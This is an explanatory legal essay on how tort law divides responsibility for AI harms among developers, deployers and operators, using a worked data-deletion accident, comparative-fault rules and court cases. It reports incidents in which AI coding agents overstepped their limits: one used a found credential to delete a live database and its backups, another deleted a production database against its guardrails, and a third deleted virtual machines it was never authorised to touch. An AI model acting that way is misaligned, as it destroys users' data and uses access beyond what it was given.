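# Dividing responsibility for AI harms among developers, deployers, operators and AI systems

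## The parties, the terms and one worked accident

An AI system that causes harm usually has several companies and people behind it. One company trained the model, another may have built a product on it, and a third may have been running that product when the harm occurred. Courts have long had to divide responsibility for accidents that involve, for example, a manufacturer, a contractor and a careless user. This is harder with AI agents, which take actions such as changing files or sending payments rather than only producing text, because no person may have chosen the step that does the damage. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) writes that the user did not fully choose the harmful path and the developer did not specifically foresee it. Yao also complains that public argument tends to assign all responsibility to one party, either the person who gave the instruction or the company that built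 the system, although the law has tools for dividing a loss.

### Developers, deployers and operators

A developer trains or substantially modifies an AI model. A deployer builds a model into a product or service and offers it to others. An operator is the person or firm running or supervising the system when the harm occurs, such as the driver of a partly automated car or an employee who assigns a task to an AI agent.

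A data loss in April 2026 involved all three. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent hit a credential problem while working in a staging environment (a practice area separate from the live system). In an unrelated file it found a token, a kind of password for software, that gave access to the company's cloud provider. It used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also wiped the backups, according to *When the Machine Guesses* (SecureWorld, 2026).

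Anthropic was the developer, the maker of Cursor was the deployer, and PocketOS was the operator. The cloud provider, Railway, fits none of these roles, but an analysis on the legal-commentary site Mondaq faults it for keeping the backups in the same place as the live data. Railway added a delay before deletions only after the accident. The analysis also faults a configuration that let destructive commands run without a person's approval, and suspects that whoever set up the Cursor installation was responsible. That could be the deployer or the operator, depending on whose job it was to turn approval on, so even the assignment of roles can be disputed. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, from August 2026, also counts the cloud provider among the parties who may share responsibility, and adds that open models, which anyone can download and build on, make responsibility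 even harder to divide.

One company can fill several roles. In March 2026, Claude Code deleted the entire production database of DataTalks.Club, a course platform founded by Alexey Grigorev, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Grigorev's cloud host restored the data. Anthropic trains the model in Claude Code and sells the product, so it was both developer and deployer. A deployer that heavily retrains a model before selling it also becomes a developer.

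Companies and legislators use the same terms differently. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a "developer" is a customer of OpenAI's API, the interface through which outside software calls a model. Such a customer is usually a deployer, though some are also their own end users, and OpenAI sometimes takes the role itself. Askell and Carlsmith call the same kind of customer an "operator" in *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding Anthropic document. In the EU AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "deployer" is any party that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal purposes, while "operator" covers six kinds of party, including importers and distributors. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) traces these six roles through the law and describes how a firm can change from one to another.

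| Role | OpenAI's word | Anthropic's word | EU AI Act's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the model | OpenAI itself | Anthropic itself | provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Deployer: builds and offers the product | developer | operator | provider of an AI system, often a "downstream provider" |
| Operator: runs or supervises it | user | user | deployer, if the use is professional |

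### Four questions about one loss

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things: who caused the harm, who was at fault, who must pay the victim, or who bears the cost in the end. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and a good answer to one may be a bad answer to another.

Causing a harm is different from being at fault for it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, ran an experiment in which 199 Americans acted as mock jurors in cases about generative AI. The participants first practised on the case of a retired man who had lost $100,000 in Social Security benefits to identity theft. Living past retirement age contributed to his loss, because he would otherwise have had no benefits to steal, but it was not a fault. He had also forged his parents' will to take his sister's share of their house, which was wrong but had nothing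 to do with the theft. Finally, he had published his Social Security number online, where the thief found it. Only publishing the number counts as a fault for which the law might reduce his claim.

The party at fault is not always the one that pays. An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness without having been careless itself, and a person who was badly at fault may have no money. An AI system cannot be made to pay, whatever people think of its conduct, because it is not a legal person and cannot be sued.

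The victim bears the loss if nobody pays compensation, and a party that does pay may pass the cost on to others. Microsoft's chatbot Bing ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Nguyen and colleagues note that two such corporations can agree by contract how to share the loss, either before any harm or in a settlement afterwards. They therefore treat the split between developer and deployer as mostly a matter for contract law. That seems right for two large companies with lawyers, but less so for a small deployer that has accepted a developer's standard terms. Insurers and customers may also bear part of the cost. In *Escola*, a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Traynor of the Supreme Court of California argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the expense across the public through its prices.

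### Cause, carelessness and strict liability

A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. To apply the test, one imagines the same events with only that factor changed. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the test with a surgeon who does not wash his hands and a patient who dies of an infection. If the surgeon had washed them, the patient would not have been infected. Many factors pass this test, including the patient's decision to have the operation, so legal liability requires more than but-for causation.

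Tort law usually requires negligence, which is roughly carelessness that causes foreseeable harm to someone the careless party had a duty to protect. An American claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, that the injury would not have happened without the breach, that the legal connection between the two is close enough, and that there was damage. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a 2026 paper on crimes that involve AI agents, gives a shorter list for the United Kingdom.

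Negligence requires a duty, a breach, harm that the breach caused, and loss. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the American version to three tests for their jurors: whether a reasonably careful party would have acted differently, whether the harm probably would not have happened if the party had done so, and whether one could reasonably foresee the same kind of harm if someone did the same kind of thing on another occasion. The last test depends on what a reasonable observer could foresee about such conduct, regardless of what the defendant knew.

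*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that foreseeability makes negligence hard to apply to users of AI agents, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how specifically it is described. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that this agent would delete this folder on this afternoon. It is much easier to predict that an agent with delete rights will sooner or later delete the wrong thing, and each published incident makes it easier. Yao accepts that the broad description helps to show that some duty of care exists. But it gives a court little help in dividing the fault among several parties who all should have seen the danger.

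Under strict liability, a victim suing a developer would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but would still have to show that the product caused the loss and, in most product cases, that it was defective. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that, as the law stands, judges will probably not hold AI makers strictly liable, at least where the judges regard the technology as useful to society. Victims would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, even though the industry has not settled what reasonable practice is.

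Lawyers call a harm an indivisible injury when nobody can separate it into parts caused by different parties. If one party's mistake had destroyed a company's invoices and another's had destroyed its contracts, each could pay for what it destroyed. When a single command wipes everything, nobody can divide the damage this way, so the parties' shares can't be worked out from the damage alone.

### The accident

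Suppose a developer sees in testing that its model sometimes deletes data when something blocks its task, and releases the model anyway. A deployer builds an agent on the model and gives it the right to delete files without requiring a person to confirm each deletion. A client firm sets the agent to work on its storage system. The system warns the employee in charge that an administrator's password is in a file the agent can read, and the employee ignores the warning. The employee and the client firm count as one party, the operator.

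Then something blocks the agent's task. The agent sends a single delete command, using both its own delete rights and the administrator's password, and destroys records that the client firm was holding for another company. The records were worth $1,000,000 and nobody can recover them. All three parties were careless, but the company that lost its records was not.

The invented case is realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an incident in which a user authorised the model GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find them, picked three others without asking, and ran a destructive cleanup on those. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on a test of whether models avoid overwriting a user's data, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI described the absolute rate of such misbehaviour as low and advised users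 to supervise the model's work as a coding agent. It also lets API customers set their own policy on when the model must ask for confirmation while using a computer, the kind of precaution the deployer in the invented case left out. Developers can also make the models themselves safer. By September 2026, OpenAI had found the newer GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including those that cause data loss.

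One of the cases Nguyen and colleagues gave their mock jurors resembles this accident. A restaurant owner asks an agent to fix a slow website, and the agent frees up space on a shared server by deleting a neighbour's business data, causing a $100,000 loss. The jurors could also blame the neighbour, who had ignored two emails recommending backups and clear labels. The victim in the worked accident is blameless, so the whole $1,000,000 must be divided among the developer, deployer and operator.

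How the three failures combined depends on a rule in the storage system, which none of the three parties chose.

In version A, the system deletes another company's records only if a command carries both valid delete rights and the administrator's password. Avoiding any one of the three failures would have prevented the deletion. If the model had stopped and asked when it was blocked, it would never have sent the command. If there had been a confirmation step, a person would have seen the deletion and refused it. If the operator had heeded the warning and removed the password, the system would have rejected the command.

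In version B, the system accepts either one, so the developer's failure combined with either the deployer's or the operator's was enough to destroy the records. Adding a confirmation step alone would not have prevented the loss, because the password bypasses it. Nor would removing the password alone, because the agent could still have used its own delete rights.

| Who takes precautions | Version A | Version B |
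|---|---|---|
| Nobody (what happened) | $1,000,000 lost | $1,000,000 lost |
| Developer only | no loss | no loss |
| Deployer only | no loss | $1,000,000 lost |
| Operator only | no loss | $1,000,000 lost |
| Deployer and operator, but not developer | no loss | no loss |

All three failures pass the but-for test in version A, but only the developer's passes in version B. There, the deployer can truthfully say that the records would have been lost anyway because of the operator's failure, and the operator can say the same of the deployer's. Yet the records would have survived if both had taken care.

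An equal split of version A, $333,333 each, reflects that each failure was as necessary as the others but ignores how careless each party was. The operator had a specific warning and did not act on it, and the developer knew of the fault and sent it out to every customer. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies which host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

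Version B is more awkward. Under the but-for test, the developer would pay the full $1,000,000. The deployer and the operator were both careless, but each would pay nothing because the other was careless too. Keeping the shares from version A would reflect that everyone behaved exactly as before, but it would charge the deployer and the operator as if either could have prevented the loss alone. What share should each of the three bear, and should it depend on a rule in the storage system that none of them chose?

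## How courts turn causes and faults into percentages

A court must decide which of the three parties are liable before it can divide the $1,000,000. The company that lost its records must prove every element of negligence against each party, including duty, breach, factual cause and proximate cause (a close enough legal connection between the breach and the loss). As a rule, the court assigns a percentage only to a party that the company has proved liable in this way.

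### Duty, breach and factual cause

Duty is the least certain step in the example accident. Neither the developer nor the deployer had a contract with the company that lost its records, and the deletion physically injured nobody. Many American courts reject negligence claims for purely financial loss when the parties had no contract, and the law is unsettled on whether deleted data counts as damaged property. If the court does find a duty, breach is fairly easy to prove against all three.

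Factual cause usually means but-for cause, and a careless defendant can win on this point alone. CALI's open casebook chapter *Negligence* includes a suit against a county over an accident at its transfer station. The claimants complained that nobody had warned them, but the court found that the missing warning did not cause the accident, because the danger was obvious and they already knew of it. A developer that failed to warn a deployer that its model might delete data could use the same defence if the deployer had already seen the model do so.

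The test breaks down when either of two failures would have caused the harm by itself. In version B, it excuses both the deployer and the operator. A Minnesota court faced this problem in 1920 in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, where a locomotive fire merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. The court let the jury hold the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even if the other fire would have burned the property anyway. This became the substantial-factor test, which gives a sensible answer for the fires but leaves jurors to decide what makes a factor substantial. The third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, has dropped "substantial factor" from its definition of factual cause.

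The NESS test is more exact. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set", a name the legal scholar Richard Wright gave to an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A factor is a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without it. In version B, the developer's failure and the deployer's failure form such a set, because an agent with its own delete rights and no confirmation step did not need the password. The developer's failure would have destroyed nothing by itself, so the deployer's failure is a cause. The developer's failure and the exposed password form another sufficient set, so the operator's failure is also a cause.

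All three parties are therefore causes under NESS in both versions of the accident. The test gives only a yes or a no, and philosophers dispute whether one cause can be more of a cause than another.

### When a later act ends an earlier party's liability

A party whose carelessness was a factual cause of harm can still avoid liability at the proximate cause stage, for example by showing that there was a superseding cause. This is a later act so independent of the original danger that the court relieves the earlier party of all liability. A later person's carelessness rarely qualifies if the earlier party could have foreseen it. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, ran into a poorly protected roadworks site and injured a worker. New York's highest court refused to relieve the contractor of liability, because a car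 entering the site was the danger that a proper barrier would have reduced.

Under this reasoning, the operator's carelessness would not release the other two parties from liability. People do leave passwords in readable files, and deployers add confirmation steps partly because their customers make mistakes.

The developer might instead blame the agent, since no person chose the deletion. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that an AI system's autonomy can shield everyone behind it from liability by obscuring causation and what people could have foreseen. They want courts to treat the system's observable features as evidence about the people who shaped it: how it pursues goals as evidence of their intent, how it predicts outcomes as evidence of their foresight, and its safety design as evidence of their standard of care. A causal graph would then connect these features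 to the developers, the firms that retrained the model, the deployers and the users. This could help where nobody had seen the behaviour before. In the worked accident, the agent's autonomy is a weak excuse because the developer had seen its model do the same thing in testing.

A developer has a better defence if the deployer has modified the model. Makers of industrial machines have often raised this defence, and American courts disagree about it. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a buyer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to suit its production, and a worker's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for a change that destroyed a key safety feature, even if the change was foreseeable. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984) that a maker could remain liable if it should have foreseen the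 alteration and its own design defect was still a cause.

Suppose the deployer had retrained the model, and the retrained model no longer asked before deleting data. If the original model had asked reliably, the developer resembles the maker of the moulding machine and would probably escape liability under the New York approach. In New Jersey it would have to argue that it could not have foreseen the retraining, which is hard for a company that sells retraining as a service. But if the original model already deleted data when something blocked its task, the developer's own fault persisted after the retraining, and neither approach clearly releases it. A deployer that only connects a model to tools and gives it delete rights has used the model in the ordinary way, without modifying it.

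A finding of superseding cause shifts the whole loss to the later party. Courts were more tempted to make this finding when they could not assign the earlier party a small share.

### From all-or-nothing to percentages

For most of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, a victim who was even 1% at fault usually recovered nothing, however careless the defendant had been. Lawyers trace this rule, called contributory negligence, to the English case *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809). Courts softened it with exceptions. The best known, "last clear chance", let a careless victim recover if the defendant had the final opportunity to avoid the accident.

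The Supreme Court of Florida abandoned the rule of contributory negligence in *Hoffman v. Jones* (1973). A Florida statute had adopted English common law as it stood on 4 July 1776, but the judges found no clear rule of contributory negligence before 1809, so they considered themselves free to change it.

California's Supreme Court followed in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975). Nga Li had turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic, and a speeding taxi had gone through a yellow light and hit her car. The trial judge found both drivers careless and, under the rule of contributory negligence, gave her nothing. The Supreme Court held that liability based on fault should be in proportion to that fault. It also noted that juries often ignored the contributory negligence rule and quietly reduced the damages instead. By then, twenty-five states had replaced that rule by statute.

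California and Florida both chose "pure" comparative fault, which reduces the victim's damages by the victim's own percentage of fault, so the victim recovers something unless entirely to blame. Most other states bar recovery once the victim's fault reaches a threshold. A victim who is half at fault gets nothing under a 50% bar but half the damages under a 51% bar.

To see the difference, change the worked accident so that the company that lost its records had ignored repeated advice to keep a copy.

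| Owner's fault share | Contributory negligence | 50% bar | 51% bar | Pure comparative fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| 49% | $0 | $510,000 | $510,000 | $510,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 51% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $490,000 |
| 90% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

With several defendants, the result under a bar also depends on whose fault the court compares with the victim's. Suppose the jury assigns 34% of the fault to the injured owner and 22% each to the developer, the deployer and the operator. A court that adds the defendants' shares together compares 34% with 66% and awards the owner $660,000. A Wisconsin court compares the owner's share with each defendant's separately, and the owner recovers nothing because 34% is more than 22%. This can happen more easily when more companies are in the chain behind an AI product.

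Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, counted twelve states with the pure rule, twenty-one with a 51% bar and eleven with a 50% bar. Michigan and South Dakota had rules of their own, and Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still used contributory negligence. The June 2026 update of Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence Comparative Fault Laws Chart* (2018) lists the same number of jurisdictions with contributory negligence, although the District now applies a 51% bar to pedestrians and cyclists. Florida's legislature replaced the pure rule with a 51% bar for most negligence claims in 2023.

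A bar is usually defended on the ground that a person who was mostly to blame should not collect from someone less to blame. Best and Donohue find that politics better explains why states adopt one. Between 1969 and 1984, 10 of the 11 states that changed the rule through their courts chose the pure form, which has no bar, while 22 of the 26 that changed it through legislation chose a bar, and insurers had lobbied the legislators.

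### What goes into a percentage

None of these rules contains a method for arriving at 34% or 22%. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* deals with cases with more than two parties. Its section 8 lists two factors. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including any awareness of the risk, indifference to it or intent to cause the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The section doesn't assign weights to these factors, so a jury may base its percentages almost entirely on one of them.

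English judges, who decide these cases without juries, weigh similar factors. Under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, the judge reduces the claimant's damages by whatever is "just and equitable" in view of the claimant's share of the responsibility. Judges assess that share by blameworthiness and causative potency, roughly how badly each party behaved and how much its conduct contributed to the damage. A careless driver often bears a larger share than an equally careless pedestrian, partly because a car can do so much more harm. Judges use the same two considerations to divide a loss among defendants. Goudkamp's *Apportionment of damages for contributory negligence* describes most of the common-law world as leaving judges considerable latitude over the figure.

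According to UBC Wiki's *Torts/Apportionment of liability*, Canadian courts divide liability by comparing how far each party departed from the standard of care, and they disregard the relative causal potency of what each one did. Judges therefore don't have to decide which of several necessary causes was stronger, but they must still compare different kinds of carelessness.

### Comparing a defective product with a careless user

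The comparison looks even harder when one party is strictly liable, meaning liable whether or not it was careless. If a court held an AI developer strictly liable for a defective model, there might be no carelessness on the developer's part to compare with the operator's.

In *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978), the Supreme Court of California considered whether to divide a loss between a product defect and the victim's own carelessness. Kirk Daly's Opel hit a metal divider on a Los Angeles freeway, the driver's door came open, and Daly was thrown out and killed. His family sued over the design of the door latch. The defendants brought evidence that he had been drunk and had used neither the seat belt nor the door lock. Opponents of dividing the loss said that a defect and a person's carelessness were too different to compare. Justice Jefferson, dissenting on this point, likened the jury's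 task to adding a quart of milk to a three-foot metal bar and deciding what percentage of the total each made up.

The majority largely conceded the point about logic. In a case like Daly's, it wrote, neither fault nor conduct is really compared, and "equitable apportionment or allocation of loss" might be a better name for the exercise. It argued instead that apportionment would preserve the purposes of strict liability. Victims would still not have to prove negligence, and manufacturers would still bear the cost of their defects and spread it through their prices, except for the part due to the victim's own carelessness. Manufacturers would also have almost as much reason to make safe products, since they could not count on the next victim being careless. Juries in shipping cases had also long reduced the damages of careless sailors whose employers were strictly liable for an unseaworthy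 ship.

These are good reasons for sharing the loss, but they don't give a jury a way to measure the shares. Justice Clark, who joined the majority, thought nobody had a way to do this, even for ordinary negligence. He imagined a crash among three drivers, one drunk, one speeding and one who had run a stop signal, and wrote that neither logic nor experience could show how much of the loss belonged to each. He proposed reducing every careless victim's damages by the same fixed percentage, such as 30%, 50% or 70%, instead of setting percentages case by case. The court did not adopt this rule, which he admitted was arbitrary but which would have let lawyers predict results and settle more cases.

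Later that year the Supreme Court of California extended the approach to co-defendants in *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart*, a case about a shopping trolley that injured a customer. The jury had assigned 80% of the responsibility to the supermarket, which had been careless, and 20% to the trolley's maker, which was only strictly liable. The court upheld that division instead of an equal split. The supermarket resembles a firm that carelessly runs a defective AI agent. In 2025 a federal jury in Florida divided responsibility in a comparable way between Tesla and a driver using its Autopilot.

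### How consistent the percentages are

In *Dividing Responsibility*, Votruba (2020) gave participants one description of a car accident and asked them to divide responsibility among the defendant, the claimant and outside factors. The defendant's share varied widely, which suggests that jurors lack a shared sense of what the factors require. Part of the variation came from whether participants tended to attribute behaviour to a person's character or to the situation. Participants also preferred multiples of ten, which matters where one percentage point can decide whether a claimant recovers half the damages or nothing. A real jury has to agree on a figure, which may even out some of these differences. In *Li*, the Supreme Court of California worried that juries would reach that figure by simply averaging their members' private guesses.

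Judges are not obviously more precise. Goudkamp and Nolan, in *Contributory Negligence in the Twenty-First Century*, studied 368 trial decisions in England and Wales from 2000 to 2014. Defendants who argued that the claimant had been careless succeeded in 60% of claims, and the average reduction in damages in those claims was 40.5%, according to their summary for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law. The most common reductions were simple fractions such as one-half. Judges who choose similar figures for different accidents may still disagree about the same accident. In the Scottish case *Jackson v Murray*, a car hit a 13-year-old girl who had stepped out from behind her school minibus. The trial judge put 90% of the responsibility on the girl, the appeal court put 70% on her, and the UK Supreme Court put 50% on her in 2015, with two of the five judges dissenting.

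Such corrections are uncommon. *Contributory negligence and its practical application in the courts*, by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, describes Goudkamp and Nolan's later study of 112 claims in the Court of Appeal. It reports that appeals succeed more often when they dispute whether the claimant was careless at all than when they dispute the percentage.

Real juries also seem to adjust their findings to the result they want. *Comparative Negligence and Jury Behavior* (Shanley, 1985) examined 675 car-accident trials in San Francisco County, about half under contributory negligence and half under comparative fault. The switch to comparative fault raised awards by less than it could have, because juries did not strictly follow either rule.

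Best and Donohue looked for the same behaviour around the 51% bar by comparing 388 jury verdicts from states with the pure rule with 435 from states with the bar, all from 2001 and 2005. Nearly all the juries in states with the bar probably knew that crossing it would leave the victim with no damages.

| Fault assigned to the victim | Pure rule | 51% bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% of verdicts | 52.0% of verdicts |
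| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% |

After controlling for the type of claim, the parties and the state's population, Best and Donohue found that victims were 21.5 percentage points less likely to be assigned more than half the fault in states that bar victims who are mostly at fault from recovering damages. Some of this difference must come from which cases are brought, since a victim who expects 80% of the blame has little reason to sue in those states. Best and Donohue argue that this cannot explain the extra verdicts at or just below 50%, because nobody can predict a jury's figure so exactly.

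That reply is only partly convincing. The figures are shares of all verdicts, so if cases with very careless victims never reach a jury, the share in every other range rises. Among verdicts at 50% or below, juries chose exactly 50% about equally often under the two rules, in 20.5% of cases under the pure rule and 22.6% under the bar. They still chose 40% to 49% less often under the pure rule (15.5%) than under the bar (21.1%), which is better evidence that some juries lower the victim's share to save the claim. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the comparison is observational, and few of their mock jurors moved a share across such a threshold.

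### Two juries and one accident

In version A, a jury applying section 8 has to divide 100% among the developer, the deployer and the operator. One jury might assign 60% to the developer and 20% to each of the others. The developer knew from its own tests that the model sometimes deleted data but released the model to every customer anyway, and neither the deployer nor the operator could repair it. The deployer should have required confirmation but may not have known about the test results. The operator's warning was about a password, not the risk that an agent might delete records.

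Another jury might think the operator behaved worst, because it had a specific warning about this system and could have removed the password in minutes but did nothing. The deployer chose to let an agent delete files without a person's approval. The developer's model misbehaved only sometimes, and the developer could reasonably expect firms that gave it such power to add safeguards. This jury could assign 20% to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 50% to the operator.

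| Party | First jury | Second jury |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Deployer | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Operator | $200,000 | $500,000 |

Both juries considered how aware each party was of the risk and how strongly its conduct was connected to the harm, and an appeal court would have trouble calling either verdict unreasonable. Yet the developer's share differs by $400,000 on identical facts. Joint and several liability could then change who pays.

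In version B, the same juries could consider that the developer was the only party that could have prevented the loss on its own. Under section 8 or the English test, that is a reason to raise the developer's share, though neither sets the amount. For a Canadian judge, the storage system's rule would not change the shares, because each party was exactly as careless as in version A.

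## Who pays once the percentages are set

Suppose a jury in version A assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the deployer and 30% to the operator. By the time of the verdict, the deployer, a small start-up, has closed down with no money or insurance. Either the company that lost its records must absorb the deployer's $500,000 share, or the two defendants that can still pay must cover it.

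### When one party cannot pay

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share of the fault, and the victim bears the rest of the loss. The developer pays $200,000 and the operator pays $300,000, so the owner of the records recovers half of its loss although it did nothing wrong.

Under joint and several liability, the owner may collect the whole $1,000,000 from any one liable defendant. The traditional reason is that each party's carelessness was a cause of the entire indivisible injury, so each owes the victim full compensation. A defendant that has paid more than its share can then recover the excess from the others, a right called contribution.

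A right to contribution is worth little against a bankrupt company. If the owner collects everything from the operator, the operator can recover $200,000 from the developer but nothing from the bankrupt deployer, so it bears $800,000. If the owner instead collects everything from the developer, the same verdict costs the developer $700,000 rather than $200,000.

In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), the California Court of Appeal solved this problem by reallocating the missing share. A jury had awarded a couple $1.5 million and assigned 10% of the responsibility to a hospital, 40% to a doctor named Lurie and 50% to another doctor, Schlossman. Schlossman filed for bankruptcy, so the hospital paid $500,000 and Lurie paid $1 million. Lurie wanted to split Schlossman's $750,000 share equally, which would have left the hospital bearing $525,000, or 35% of the award, for 10% of the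 fault. The court instead divided the share in proportion to fault, one to four. The hospital therefore bore $300,000 and Lurie $1.2 million, so Lurie owed the hospital $200,000. The two would divide anything they later recovered from Schlossman in the same ratio.

In the example accident, the developer's and operator's shares are in a ratio of two to three, so the developer takes on $200,000 of the deployer's $500,000 and the operator $300,000.

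| Rule, with the deployer insolvent | Owner collects | Developer bears | Operator bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several, no reallocation, owner collects from operator | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Joint and several, no reallocation, owner collects from developer | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several, equal split of the shortfall | $1,000,000 | $450,000 | $550,000 |
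| Joint and several, proportional reallocation | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |

Proportional reallocation depends only on the ratio between the solvent parties' shares of fault, so a party with very little fault can owe a very large amount. LexPlug's *Gehres v. City of Phoenix* describes an Arizona case in which the party with 95% of the fault was insolvent and the others had 2% and 3%. The court held that making those two pay the entire judgment did not violate their constitutional rights. Under proportional reallocation, they would bear 40% and 60% of the loss, the same as the developer and operator above, who had ten times as much fault. Arizona's legislature later replaced joint and several liability with several liability for most claims over injury, death and property damage.

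The Supreme Court of California had kept joint and several liability in *American Motorcycle Assn. v. Superior Court* (1978), three years after *Li*. It reasoned that without the rule, many victims would not be fully compensated whenever a responsible party could not pay. Justice Clark, who had proposed fixed percentage reductions in *Daly*, dissented because he thought the extent of fault should govern the extent of liability, but he accepted the rule where the victim was blameless. Somebody has to bear the insolvent party's share, and the solvent defendants, unlike a blameless victim, were at least careless.

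The question is harder when the victim was also careless. Zavos argued in *Comparative Fault and the Insolvent Defendant* that such a victim should share the insolvent defendant's portion with the other defendants. Suppose the owner of the records was 20% at fault, the developer 16%, the insolvent deployer 40% and the operator 24%. Under California's rule, the owner still collects $800,000 from the two solvent defendants. Under Zavos's proposal, the owner absorbs a third of the deployer's $400,000 and collects about $667,000. The Court of Appeal in *Paradise Valley* dismissed this idea as "sterile logic", although the Miners were blameless and the court didn't need to decide the point. Zavos's rule is more consistent with comparative fault, since the owner was more at fault than the developer.

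### Hybrid rules

Many American states combine the two kinds of liability. Some impose joint and several liability only on a defendant whose share of fault reaches a threshold, which is more than 50% in Texas and 60% in New Jersey. With shares of 20% and 30%, the developer and the operator are both below these thresholds, and the owner collects only $500,000. But one of the juries imagined earlier put 60% on the developer, which would make it liable for the full $1,000,000 in either state. Jurors who prefer round numbers may choose 60% without knowing that, in New Jersey, the developer would owe only $590,000 at 59%.

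California divides liability by the kind of loss. According to a court opinion quoted by the legal research service Alexi, defendants there are only severally liable for non-economic damages, such as pain and grief. The rule was meant to protect a defendant with very little fault from paying the share of an insolvent defendant with much more fault. Liability for economic loss remains joint, so the owner of the records would still collect everything. Suppose instead that the accident had injured a person, with $400,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $600,000 in damages for pain. With the deployer insolvent, that person would collect all of the $400,000 but only half of the $600,000, for a total of $700,000.

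These rules matter a great deal to AI developers because the largest ones have far more money than most firms that build on their models. Under joint liability, the developer is the natural party to collect from, even if its share of responsibility is small.

### Settlements and absent parties

Most defendants settle before a verdict, and the court must then decide how the settlement changes what the others owe. Suppose the deployer is solvent after all and settles with the owner for $100,000. Under joint and several liability, the court usually subtracts that sum from the award as a settlement credit, and the developer and operator owe the remaining $900,000. They often can't recover the rest of the deployer's share from it, because many states protect a party that settles in good faith from contribution claims. Under several liability, the developer still owes $200,000 and the operator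 $300,000, so the owner receives $600,000 in total.

Justice Clark thought the joint rule could make the defendant less at fault pay more of the loss. In his example, a defendant with 90% of the fault settles early for perhaps half of its liability, and the defendant with 10% must pay the remaining 55% of the loss. This risk gives each party a reason to settle before the others, whatever its share of the fault.

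Under several liability, a victim who settles with some defendants risks recovering less than the full damages but can also recover more. Quimbee's *Roland v. Bernstein* describes an Arizona malpractice case in which an anaesthetist and a hospital had each settled for $700,000. The jury then set the damages at $1,965,000 and assigned 47% of the fault to the neurosurgeon, who had gone to trial. Crediting the settlements against the damages would have left the surgeon owing $565,000. The Arizona court refused the credit, so the surgeon owed 47% of the damages, or $923,550, and the patient's total came to about $2.32 million, more than the damages the jury had set. According to a later opinion excerpted on vLex's *Roland v. Bernstein* page, the court reasoned that a defendant who refused to settle should not gain from a good bargain the victim struck with someone else.

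For these calculations, the jury needs to assign fault to parties that aren't in the courtroom. In Arizona, a defendant can name a "nonparty at fault", who may have settled or never been sued (Snell & Wilmer, *Arizona Supreme Court Confirms Abolishment of Original Tortfeasor Rule*). This protects defendants from paying for someone else's carelessness, but it also rewards them for blaming absent parties. If the developer persuaded the jury that an unknown contributor to an open-source tool was 30% at fault, the owner would lose that part of the award under several liability.

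### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, a Miami jury used these rules in the first federal verdict on a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to stay attentive. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. "I was driving, I dropped my phone, and looked down," he told police, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025).

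McGee had his foot on the accelerator while he reached for the phone, overriding Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The car was going 62 miles per hour where the limit was 45, according to the Miami Herald. It ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

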